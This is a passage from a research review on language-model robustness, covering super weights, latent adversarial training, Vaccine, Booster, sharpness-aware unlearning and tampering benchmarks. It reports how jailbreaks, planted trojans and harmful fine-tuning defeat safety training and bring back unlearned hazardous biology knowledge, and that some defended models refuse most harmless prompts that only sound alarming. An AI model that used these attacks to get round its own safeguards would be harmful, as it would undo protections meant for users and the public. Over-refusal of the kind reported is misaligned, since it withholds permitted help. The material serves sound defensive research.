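Removing a super weight does its damage at once. Other weight changes are harmless when someone makes them and matter only if training continues. Take two copies of a model whose weights differ by a small vector $q$, and train both with plain gradient descent on the same data. To first order, each step changes the difference to

$$q\leftarrow(I-\eta H)\,q$$

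where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian. The difference grows along directions in which the loss curves downward, and along those whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. The Adam optimizer complicates this by keeping running averages of past gradients and their squares, so two copies with identical weights can also drift apart because their averages differ.

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (November 2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues measured this drift in a language model with 77 million parameters. They paused training, changed the weights by a nominal size of 0.00001, and continued training both the original and changed models on identical data. At the most sensitive point, step 2,000, the two models differed after 200 more steps on 35.7 percent of top next-token predictions and 16.2 percent of benchmark answers, although their validation losses stayed close. The table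 compares step 2,000 with a stable point later in the same run.

| Effect of the weight change | From step 2,000 | From step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between updates after 200 steps, relative to their size | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Answers changed on 200 PIQA questions | 28 | 0 |
| Top predictions that differ after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Generated texts still identical after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |

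PIQA questions test everyday physical knowledge. Accuracy on them stayed at 56.0 percent from step 2,000 even though 28 answers changed, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Many top predictions are only slightly ahead of the second choice, so a small shift can change which one ranks first while barely affecting the average loss. One changed word then affects everything that follows it in generated text.

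The loss hardly rises either before or after the extra training, so this is not sharpness in the usual sense, and the model would count as robust under the weight test. The 35.7 percent figure is also specific to a small model at a sensitive moment. In OLMo-1B, only 2.3 percent of top predictions differed after 200 steps, and 65.7 percent of generated texts stayed identical. The sensitive moments may be due in large part to the learning rate, whose correlation with the final difference between updates was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Liu and colleagues' own sensitivity score.

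### Worst directions, random directions and single coordinates

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for the worst direction in weight space, which none of the weight experiments above did. It used a form of PGD on the weights, with changes as large as the random ones in the same study. Most directions were safe, but a short move in the worst one degraded every ability tested in every model. This matches activation plateaus, where most small changes do little but a few directions lead to an edge much sooner.

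| How the perturbation was chosen | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| By searching for the largest effect | MELBO directions | Worst case in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* |
| At random, or without a search for harm | Random controls of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, King and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues | Small changes followed by training (Liu and colleagues) |
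| From data or meaning | Contrastive, dictionary, principal-component and trajectory directions; directions from the original wording | None |
| One coordinate at a time | Largest channel in LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Super weights |

Random tests are almost certain to miss a super weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change whose norm equals the super weight's magnitude would alter each weight by only about 1/84,000 of that magnitude. A model can therefore be robust to random changes and still collapse when one weight is removed.

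A super weight is not necessarily the worst direction. Yu and colleagues found it by tracing an unusually large activation to its source, and they compared it with other single weights and groups of weights. A change of the same length spread over many weights could do more damage, but only a search over all the weights together would find it.

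## Language models trained against activation or weight perturbations

People attack language models through their inputs with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and through their weights with harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful examples. Researchers can measure how far robustness carries over by training a model against one kind of perturbation and testing it on the other.

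Two of the three main defenses, latent adversarial training (LAT) and Vaccine, perturb activations. Casper and colleagues applied LAT to language models, and Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed it at specific harmful behaviors in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs activations so that later fine-tuning does less damage. The third defense, in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), perturbs the weights so that a model has more trouble relearning removed knowledge.

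| Defense | What training perturbs | Closest test of the same kind | Test of the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | Activations | Jailbreaks and hidden triggers in prompts | Relearning removed knowledge |
| Vaccine | Activations | Movement of activations after fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | Weights | Relearning removed knowledge | Jailbreaks |

### Latent adversarial training

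LAT turns the activation test into a min-max training objective: it looks for weights that minimize the average loss under the worst allowed change to each example's activation. In this untargeted form, the perturbation makes the right answer less likely and anything may take its place. In the targeted form of Sheshadri and colleagues, the perturbation instead makes one particular bad answer $\tilde y_i$ as likely as possible, such as compliance with a harmful request. With $h_i$ for the activation at the chosen layer and $g$ for the layers after it, that perturbation is

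$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g(h_i+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then trains to give the good answer with $\delta_i^*$ in place.

Casper and colleagues perturbed one early layer in each model, the third of 24 in the text classifier DeBERTa and the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and tried a range of limits on the perturbation's size. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, for instance 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length at each layer. They perturbed activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the model train on different answers.

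The untargeted form gave mixed results on language. Casper and colleagues planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and then trained on clean data. On DeBERTa, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust performance by only about 1 percent more than perturbing the word embeddings did. On Llama-2-7B, LAT removed trojans better with one training dataset and worse with another. Some runs, including some with random perturbations, made the trojans more entrenched.

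The targeted form did much better. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct in experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. Training used none of these attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
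| Answers already begun for the model | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimized wording (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimized wording (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The last column combines perturbations of the word embeddings with perturbations of the hidden layers, so the table does not isolate the effect of LAT. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with embedding perturbations alone, and adding hidden-layer perturbations gave the best average robustness. Untargeted LAT matched targeted LAT against some attacks and did much worse against others. The Llama-3 model lost 2.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the researchers could still find prompts by hand that got past its training.

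LAT also helped against triggers the defender knew only roughly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models that had planted triggers to prefer harmless answers, using approximate reconstructions of the triggers. A separate model scored the answers for safety. When the prompt contained the real trigger, four of the five models had negative average scores after ordinary training, but all five averaged between 0.7 and 3.8 when LAT was added.

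### From hidden perturbations to relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT against weight changes using unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous material on biology and hacking, then briefly retrained it on a tiny sample of that material. The retraining closed 74.7 percent of the gap to the original model's scores without LAT, and 59.9 percent with it.

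Much of this difference may come from the models' different starting accuracies. With an unlearning method called RMU, accuracy on the hacking questions rose from 28.4 to 35.0 percent without LAT and from 24.4 to 31.0 percent with it. Both models regained 6.6 points, but the LAT model started lower. With gradient ascent, another unlearning method, accuracy on biology rose from 37.4 to 63.0 percent without LAT and from 26.9 to 55.4 percent with it. The model without LAT had nothing left to regain, since the original model scored 62.5 percent. LAT therefore removed more knowledge, but there is little evidence that it made the weights harder to move back.

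### Measuring safety by likelihood

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, measured directly how perturbing the activations affects a model's safety training. They record a model's original response $y$ to a harmful prompt $x$, usually a refusal, and compute its negative log-likelihood:

$$N(x,y)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

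Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a perturbation of the activations raises $N$, the original response has become less likely. This is the activation test with the model's own response as the label, so nobody has to write a target answer. $N$ can also rise when the model refuses in different words or produces nonsense, so a high value does not prove that the new response is harmful.

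Gu and colleagues use perturbations that are large compared with those in the other experiments, though they describe them as minor. They give each perturbation's entries the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries, so the two vectors have the same length. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, adding the perturbation turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

Gu and colleagues' defense, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds such perturbations at layers where earlier ones had broken the model's safety training, and trains the model to give its original response anyway. The perturbations have random directions rather than ones chosen to do the most damage. After 20 training steps, the new weights are averaged with the old ones to preserve general ability. On held-out examples, the average success rate of perturbations around the most vulnerable layer fell from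 57 to 22 percent in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only from 35 to 28 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These tests used the same kind of perturbation as the training.

### Cheaper latent training

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step search for perturbations takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They run the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its fully connected blocks removed, then apply the perturbations it finds to the full model. They also freeze the model's weights and train only a small correction to its activations.

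Together, the two changes cut the computation per step by 29.6 percent and left only 0.0118 percent of the parameters to train, but they moderately reduced robustness. He and colleagues worked only with classifiers. They proved that correcting the last token's activation is not enough in general, because attention carries perturbations from earlier tokens into it.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, instead reduced the amount of training data. They used 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and none of their training examples mentioned a harmful request. The perturbation pushes the model to agree with the statement, and the model learns to disagree anyway. It is applied to the word embeddings and to layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and its Euclidean norm is at most 6. On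 Qwen3-8B, the method brought the success rates of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak close to zero, with 75 times fewer examples than standard LAT.

Merzouk and colleagues also counted how often models refused harmless prompts that sound alarming. The original model refused 53 percent of them, their own model 66 percent, and a LAT model with similar robustness 99 percent. Some of LAT's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. The LAT model of Sheshadri and colleagues complied with 99.8 percent of benign requests, but those requests were probably easier to recognize as harmless. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LAT reached higher peak safety than the paper's own method on three of four models. On the fourth, LAT reached similar safety but reduced general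 ability markedly more.

### Vaccine

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Vaccine prepares the model for this before customers fine-tune it. A weight change $V$ moves a layer's output by $Vh$. Huang, Hu and Liu call this movement harmful embedding drift when it occurs on the prompts used in safety training.

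Vaccine trains the model to tolerate such movements. It adds a perturbation $\epsilon_l$ to the output of the attention block in each of the $L$ layers:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)\|\le\rho}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(f_w(x_i;\,\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L),\,y_i\big)$$

The prompts $x_i$ are harmful requests and the answers $y_i$ are safe. A single gradient step approximates the maximum, as in SAM. All layers share one perturbation budget, so layers where the loss is steeper get larger perturbations. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls the formulation exactly the same as LAT's. Vaccine has a different goal, which is to protect against changes to the weights.

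In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to label film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 examples with a varying share of harmful ones mixed in. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers to 500 harmful prompts that were unsafe after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Standard safety training | Vaccine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
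| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 3.4 |

Vaccine gave fewer unsafe answers in every row, but most of its advantage was already present in the first row, where none of the data was harmful. The increase from that row measures the effect of the harmful examples themselves. When 5 percent of the data was harmful, they added 4.0 points under standard training and only 0.4 under Vaccine. At 20 percent, they added 11.4 points under standard training and 14.2 under Vaccine. So Vaccine protected against weight changes from small amounts of harmful data, but no longer did when a fifth of the data was harmful.

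The direction of the perturbation mattered. With Vaccine at $\rho=2$, 49.0 percent of answers were unsafe and accuracy on the customer's task was 93.6 percent. Random perturbations that left 56.0 percent of answers unsafe cut accuracy to 73.8 percent. Raising Vaccine's $\rho$ to 10 lowered unsafe answers to 44.2 percent and accuracy to 89.0 percent.

Huang and colleagues also found that activations moved less during fine-tuning after Vaccine than after standard training. In the standard model, this movement and the loss on safe answers began to grow at about the same step. This timing fits their explanation, though the same weight changes could have caused both increases separately.

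### Criticism and successors

Longer fine-tuning weakens Vaccine's protection. Before fine-tuning, 43.8 percent of the Vaccine model's answers were unsafe. Fine-tuning on the film reviews took about 4,000 steps and raised this to 48.2 percent. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, took about 50,000 steps and raised it to 69.4 percent, although that run also contained more harmful examples. *Antidote* (2024) reports that Vaccine and three other defenses produce more harmful answers when the customer's fine-tuning uses a larger learning rate, and that more passes through the data break defenses in a similar way. *Antibody* (2026) raises the same concern about defenses that act only during safety training.

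*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) argues that Vaccine uses too much memory because it stores activations and perturbations for every layer, and asks whether a subset of layers would be enough. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Targeted Vaccine picks layers by the size of their gradients on harmful data and defends better than the original.

Some of the researchers behind Vaccine moved from activations to weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, note that Vaccine trains only on safe answers and learns nothing from harmful ones. Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the progress that this step makes:

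$$\min_w\ L_{\text{safe}}(w)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(w)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, so it falls as the model learns to give them. To first order, the bracket equals $\alpha\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)\|$, so Booster favors weights at which the harmful loss has a small gradient. It lowered average harmful scores by up to 17.26 percent compared with Vaccine. Matching the training perturbation to the attack seems to help, though Booster also has the advantage of training on harmful answers.

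Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined the two methods in one training step. After a harmful fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B, the combination produced the least harmful text by an automatic moderation score, while Booster alone kept the most refusals, at five of ten test prompts. They suggest that activation perturbations mainly affect what a model writes and weight perturbations mainly affect whether it refuses. This is only a hypothesis, because they used just ten prompts and ran each method once.

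### Sharpness-aware unlearning

An unlearned model often recovers what it lost after a little retraining. Fan and colleagues treat this retraining as a harmful weight change and train against it with SAM:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ L_{\text{forget}}(w+v)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, so the worst $v$ is the small weight change that best restores it. $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves other abilities and is computed without the perturbation. The budget $\rho$ was 0.01, since 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

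The experiments used Zephyr-7B and the same set of hazardous biology questions as the LAT study. They started from negative preference optimization, an unlearning method that treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
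|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| With random weight noise | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| With SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |

All three models started at the same accuracy, so here the perturbations did slow relearning. SAM helped most when relearning repeated the same few examples. With 60 examples, the SAM model regained most of the knowledge too. SAM also slowed relearning from unrelated datasets. In separate experiments with news articles and Harry Potter books, it slowed relearning from the removed text. SAM reduced general ability only slightly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 44 to 42 percent.

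SAM helped RMU less. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers of the model, while relearning can change all of them.

They then tested the models with jailbreak prompts optimized to bring back the removed knowledge. Ordinary unlearning lost much of its effect, while the versions with SAM and with random weight noise lost none. Training on weight perturbations can therefore protect against at least this input attack. Worst-case directions do not seem to have been necessary here, since random noise worked as well as SAM, though it did much worse than SAM against repeated relearning.

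Fan and colleagues base their explanation on the models' outputs. Under attack, the ordinary unlearned model still behaved much like the original for the first few tokens of its answer, while the smoothed models differed from the original from the start. More thorough unlearning would protect against both relearning and jailbreaks even if the two kinds of perturbation were not directly linked. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text and cites SAM's effect on image classifiers as part of its motivation.

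### Why protection transfers only partly

The conversion between weight and activation changes is exact for one layer, so a model that tolerates large enough activation changes at that layer must also tolerate the matching weight changes. The trouble begins with the size of those changes. Suppose fine-tuning takes $T$ plain gradient steps on one layer, with learning rate $\eta$. At step $t$, the training example has activation $k_t$ and pre-activation gradient $g_t$. By the outer-product formula, a safety prompt with activation $h$ then has its pre-activation moved by

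$$\Delta W\,h=-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(k_t\cdot h)\,g_t$$

Every step whose example overlaps with $h$ adds to the movement. Over 4,000 equal steps, the total movement is 4,000 times that of one step if all the steps push the same way, and about 63 times if their directions are random. Vaccine trains against a single gradient step of fixed size, so enough fine-tuning will move the model outside the region Vaccine prepared it for. The formula also suggests why harmful examples do more damage than film reviews, since their activations probably overlap more with those of the safety prompts.

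Fine-tuning also changes the layers that were trained to tolerate the perturbation. An activation attack at layer 8 leaves the weights of layers 9 to 32 unchanged. Fine-tuning changes both the activation at layer 8 and the weights of the later layers, so it can erase the robustness instead of overcoming it. Perturbing every layer during training, as Vaccine does, partly covers this case, because a weight change in a later layer acts like another activation perturbation there. But changes across layers compound. In a chain of 32 linear layers that each stretch their input by an extra 10 percent, the output grows by about 2,000 percent, far more than the first-order estimate of 320 percent.

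SAM perturbs the same weights that relearning changes, but its budget is tiny. The first step of Adam moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate. With 7 billion weights and a rate of 0.00001, that step has a length of about 0.8, roughly 80 times SAM's budget of 0.01. Relearning that updates all the weights this way therefore leaves the region covered by SAM's training on its first step. SAM's protection must therefore extend well beyond its budget, and the objective doesn't guarantee how far.

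The same budget allows only a small change in activations. Zephyr-7B's layers normalize their inputs to a length of about 64, before a learned rescaling, so a weight change of 0.01 can move one token's pre-activation by at most about 0.64, even if the whole budget goes to a single matrix. A jailbreak adds or replaces whole tokens and can move activations much farther. The first-order link therefore probably doesn't explain SAM's success against jailbreaks, and more thorough unlearning is a more likely explanation.

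## Evaluations that alter both activations and weights

Researchers tested these defenses on different models with different attacks, so the results are hard to compare. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of perturbation to the same models. Their reasoning comes from structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times larger than those it will carry. Testing with prompts alone shows only that a model's worst behavior is at least as bad as the worst answer found. Changing the activations or weights stresses the model more than a prompt can, and may expose weaknesses that some untried prompt could also reach.

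### Eleven attacks on the same models

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added one published model, for 65 models in total. They measured the knowledge left in each model with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the input: two searches for harmful wording that used gradients, two that did not, and one prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model:

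- a perturbation of the word embeddings
- a perturbation of the activations at layer 5
- pruning, which sets the 15 percent of weights that seem least important to zero
- fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text
- fine-tuning on biology text with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank correction to the weights
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology text

Each attack had to work for every question, so the activation attack added one shared perturbation at the tokens of a fixed instruction that came before each question. Sharing the perturbation removes the advantage that per-example perturbations have over weight changes. It also stops an attack from forcing the right letter for one question without restoring any knowledge.

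### What the attacks recovered

For each method, the table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. That score is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the largest possible drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy. A score of 1 means the model guesses at random on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. The middle columns give WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent.

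| Method | How it works | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on unwanted text | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disrupts activations on unwanted text | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | Adds latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
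| RepNoise | Makes activations on unwanted text resemble noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RR | Turns activations on unwanted text away from their old directions | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes activation directions that the unwanted knowledge relies on | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

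Judged by input attacks alone, most of these methods appear to work, because five of the eight models gained no more than 2 points under the best attack. A few points of the larger gains may come from better test-taking instead of recovered knowledge, since the same attack also raised the original model's score from 70 to 75 percent.

Tampering raised the scores of seven of the eight models by more than 30 points. The exception was TAR, but its model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance has little practical value. ELM had nearly the best unlearning score but recovered completely.

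Adding LAT to RMU did not lower the worst result under tampering, which was 64 percent with LAT and 57 percent without. The LAT model started 6 points higher, so tampering raised both scores by nearly the same amount, 32 points with LAT and 31 without. LAT also made no difference to how much the model regained on Sheshadri and colleagues' hacking questions. The table gives only the result of the strongest tampering attack of any kind, so it does not show whether LAT helped against activation perturbations alone.

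Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. But four of the nine fine-tuning configurations they list ran for 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy does not affect another result, in which a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. That text is unlikely to have taught the models the hazardous answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

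### Which attacks succeed on the same models

If two attacks exploit the same weakness, they should tend to succeed on the same models. To test this, Che and colleagues made a table $A$ with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. Entry $A_{ij}$ is the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy that attack $j$ caused in model $i$. They subtracted each column's average $\bar A_j$ and weighted each model by its unlearning score $s_i$:

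$$B_{ij}=\sqrt{s_i}\,\big(A_{ij}-\bar A_j\big)$$

Che and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attacks along which the models differ most. Three components accounted for 89 percent of the variation. The first separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others, including the embedding and activation attacks. They interpret the small number of components as evidence that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

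The 89 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis centers the columns but does not put them on a common scale, so attacks with large effects dominate it. Suppose that all 11 attacks were unrelated, and that the effects of two of them had a standard deviation of 15 points across models while those of the other nine had a standard deviation of 3. Three components would still account for about 86 percent of the variation. The fine-tuning attacks had by far the largest effects, so they could dominate the first component for this reason alone.

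Correlations, which do not depend on scale, support the split better. The success rates of the input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another. The success rates of the tampering attacks correlated more weakly, both with one another and with those of the input attacks. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by these correlations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning were placed near the input attacks that use no gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning resembled each other less than the activation attacks resembled the input attacks.

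Che and colleagues then compared each kind of tampering with the input attacks, which none of the unlearning methods had trained against. They plotted these comparisons, and OwnYourAI's *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a consultancy's summary of the study, lists the numbers:

| Tampering attack | Correlation with input attacks | How often it exceeded them | Average strength relative to them |
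|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Activation perturbation | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Best adversarial fine-tuning | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

The 98 percent is consistent with the paper's result that the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of 65 models. The other percentages are probably also shares of the 65 models.

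Pruning recovers little knowledge, but the models it affects most are also the ones that input attacks affect most, so it is useful for ranking models by their vulnerability to input attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning nearly always recovers more than any prompt, so it gives a cautious estimate of the worst case, but it is almost no help in predicting which models are more vulnerable to prompts. The activation attack fell between the two, both for ranking models and for estimating the worst case. In these experiments, the best method for each purpose was a weight change.

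### Tests against attacks kept secret

The UK AI Security Institute supplied an input attack that most of the study's authors could not see. Fine-tuning was at least as effective as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations weakened, though those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning remained. On the institute's own biology test, tampering results from WMDP-Bio predicted little that ordinary WMDP-Bio accuracy did not. Tampering may therefore help predict how well a new attack works on a familiar test, but not how well a model performs on a new test.

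Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks give an evaluator information that input attacks do not. They predicted each model's worst result under input attacks from its results on a few other attacks, holding out one unlearning method at a time. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, but it did not consistently improve predictions of average results. With three predictors, each of the five best sets included at least one tampering attack. Two included the embedding attack, but none included the attack on layer 5.

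They repeated the experiment with nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning exceeded the best input attack on all eight refusal models. Three components accounted for 96 percent of the variation, but this time the first did not separate fine-tuning from the other attacks. Nine models are too few to tell whether that separation is specific to unlearning. The rule that fine-tuning finds the worst case failed for Cascade, a stronger, private input attack that uses a whole conversation instead of one prompt, because fine-tuning did not generally exceed it.

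### Unequal attacks and checkpoints

Che and colleagues put more effort into the fine-tuning attacks than the activation attacks. They ran nine fine-tuning configurations with different data and step counts, but always perturbed activations at layer 5. The fine-tuning attacks learned from up to 400 passages of text, while the activation attacks learned from 64 test questions. Someone who tried several layers and perturbation sizes might have found the activation attack to be stronger.

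The choice of layer probably matters a good deal. RMU trains only layers 5, 6 and 7, so a perturbation at layer 5 still passes through two of the layers that RMU changed. A perturbation at layer 10 would pass only through layers that RMU left unchanged. The researchers also did not match the size of the activation perturbation to the size of the weight changes, which would have required converting one budget into the other.

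The rise in accuracy after fine-tuning also depends heavily on how much the model had unlearned in the first place. An early checkpoint that still scores 60 percent can recover only about 10 points before it reaches the original model's accuracy, while a later one at 26 percent can recover 44. Weighting by unlearning score reduces the influence of early checkpoints but doesn't correct for this. The eight checkpoints of one training run are far from independent, so the 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would.

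Choosing the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score favors models that have unlearned thoroughly and kept their general abilities, whether or not they resist tampering. This method may also have picked checkpoints from different points in training for RMU with and without LAT. A fairer comparison would use two checkpoints with the same accuracy before the attack.

### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly addressed the problem of unequal effort by tuning the attacks separately for each model. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses. The nine attacks were six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and one perturbation of the embeddings. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1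 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

For each model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. Without this limit, the most harmful setting of one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59 to 18 percent. A model with that much damage may comply with a dangerous request but be unable to give useful help.

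Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests that already contain a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all weights, 0.81 for the LoRA version, and between 0.76 and 0.79 for the other three harmful attacks. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack raised scores comparatively little.

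This matches the earlier ranking, in which adversarial fine-tuning had a larger effect than perturbing embeddings or activations. But the embedding attack used a single setting from earlier work, because each run took about seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. Each fine-tuning attack had 40 attempts with different settings, and the best of 40 noisy scores tends to be high even if the settings make no difference. The benchmark also doesn't perturb hidden-layer activations, and it includes no input attacks, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would again exceed the best prompt on nearly every model.

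Its results for defended models are more informative about whether protection carries over. Four of the defenses train on activations: LAT, RR, a method that simulates removing the activation direction behind refusals, and one that pulls activations on harmful prompts together. After the harmful attacks, the models with these defenses refused about 9 to 13 percent of requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. The model defended with TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, refused 38 percent. As in the unlearning experiments, TAR lowered general ability. Its model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

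Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, including Booster and Targeted Vaccine. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Booster did much better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. Tuning its settings for that attack lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Booster was designed for weak attacks of this kind and does not protect against an attacker who can train freely.

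### What each test adds

Activation tests don't change the weights, so an evaluator can run them at one layer after another to find where a model is most vulnerable. Gu and colleagues did this before choosing which layers to train. If a perturbation at layer 20 brings back a suppressed answer, the layers after it must still be able to produce that answer. Fine-tuning usually changes many layers together, so it doesn't show where the vulnerability is.

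Activation tests can also take little computation as a first scan of the layers, but a thorough search can take more than fine-tuning. Che and colleagues used 600 forward and 600 backward passes for the activation attack, at most 16 of each by their count for fine-tuning, and thousands of forward passes for the gradient-guided input attacks. The comparison is rough because the passes handled different amounts of text. A scan with few steps can stop inside an activation plateau and miss a harmful direction.

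Fine-tuning tests are better at showing what a model still contains, provided the evaluator can show that the fine-tuning didn't teach the model the answers. *From Dormant to Deleted* includes a control for this in image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50 percent of the forgotten examples right. Fine-tuning on only the other examples raised this to nearly 100 percent. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery must have come from information left in the unlearned weights.

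Retraining a large language model from scratch for every test would take too much compute. Evaluators can instead fine-tune on text that does not contain the answers, as in the single-step experiment. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that both input attacks and weight attacks can be inconclusive, and asks how much information the test itself adds to the model. Fine-tuning on closely related text could still teach a model some of the information the test is meant to detect.

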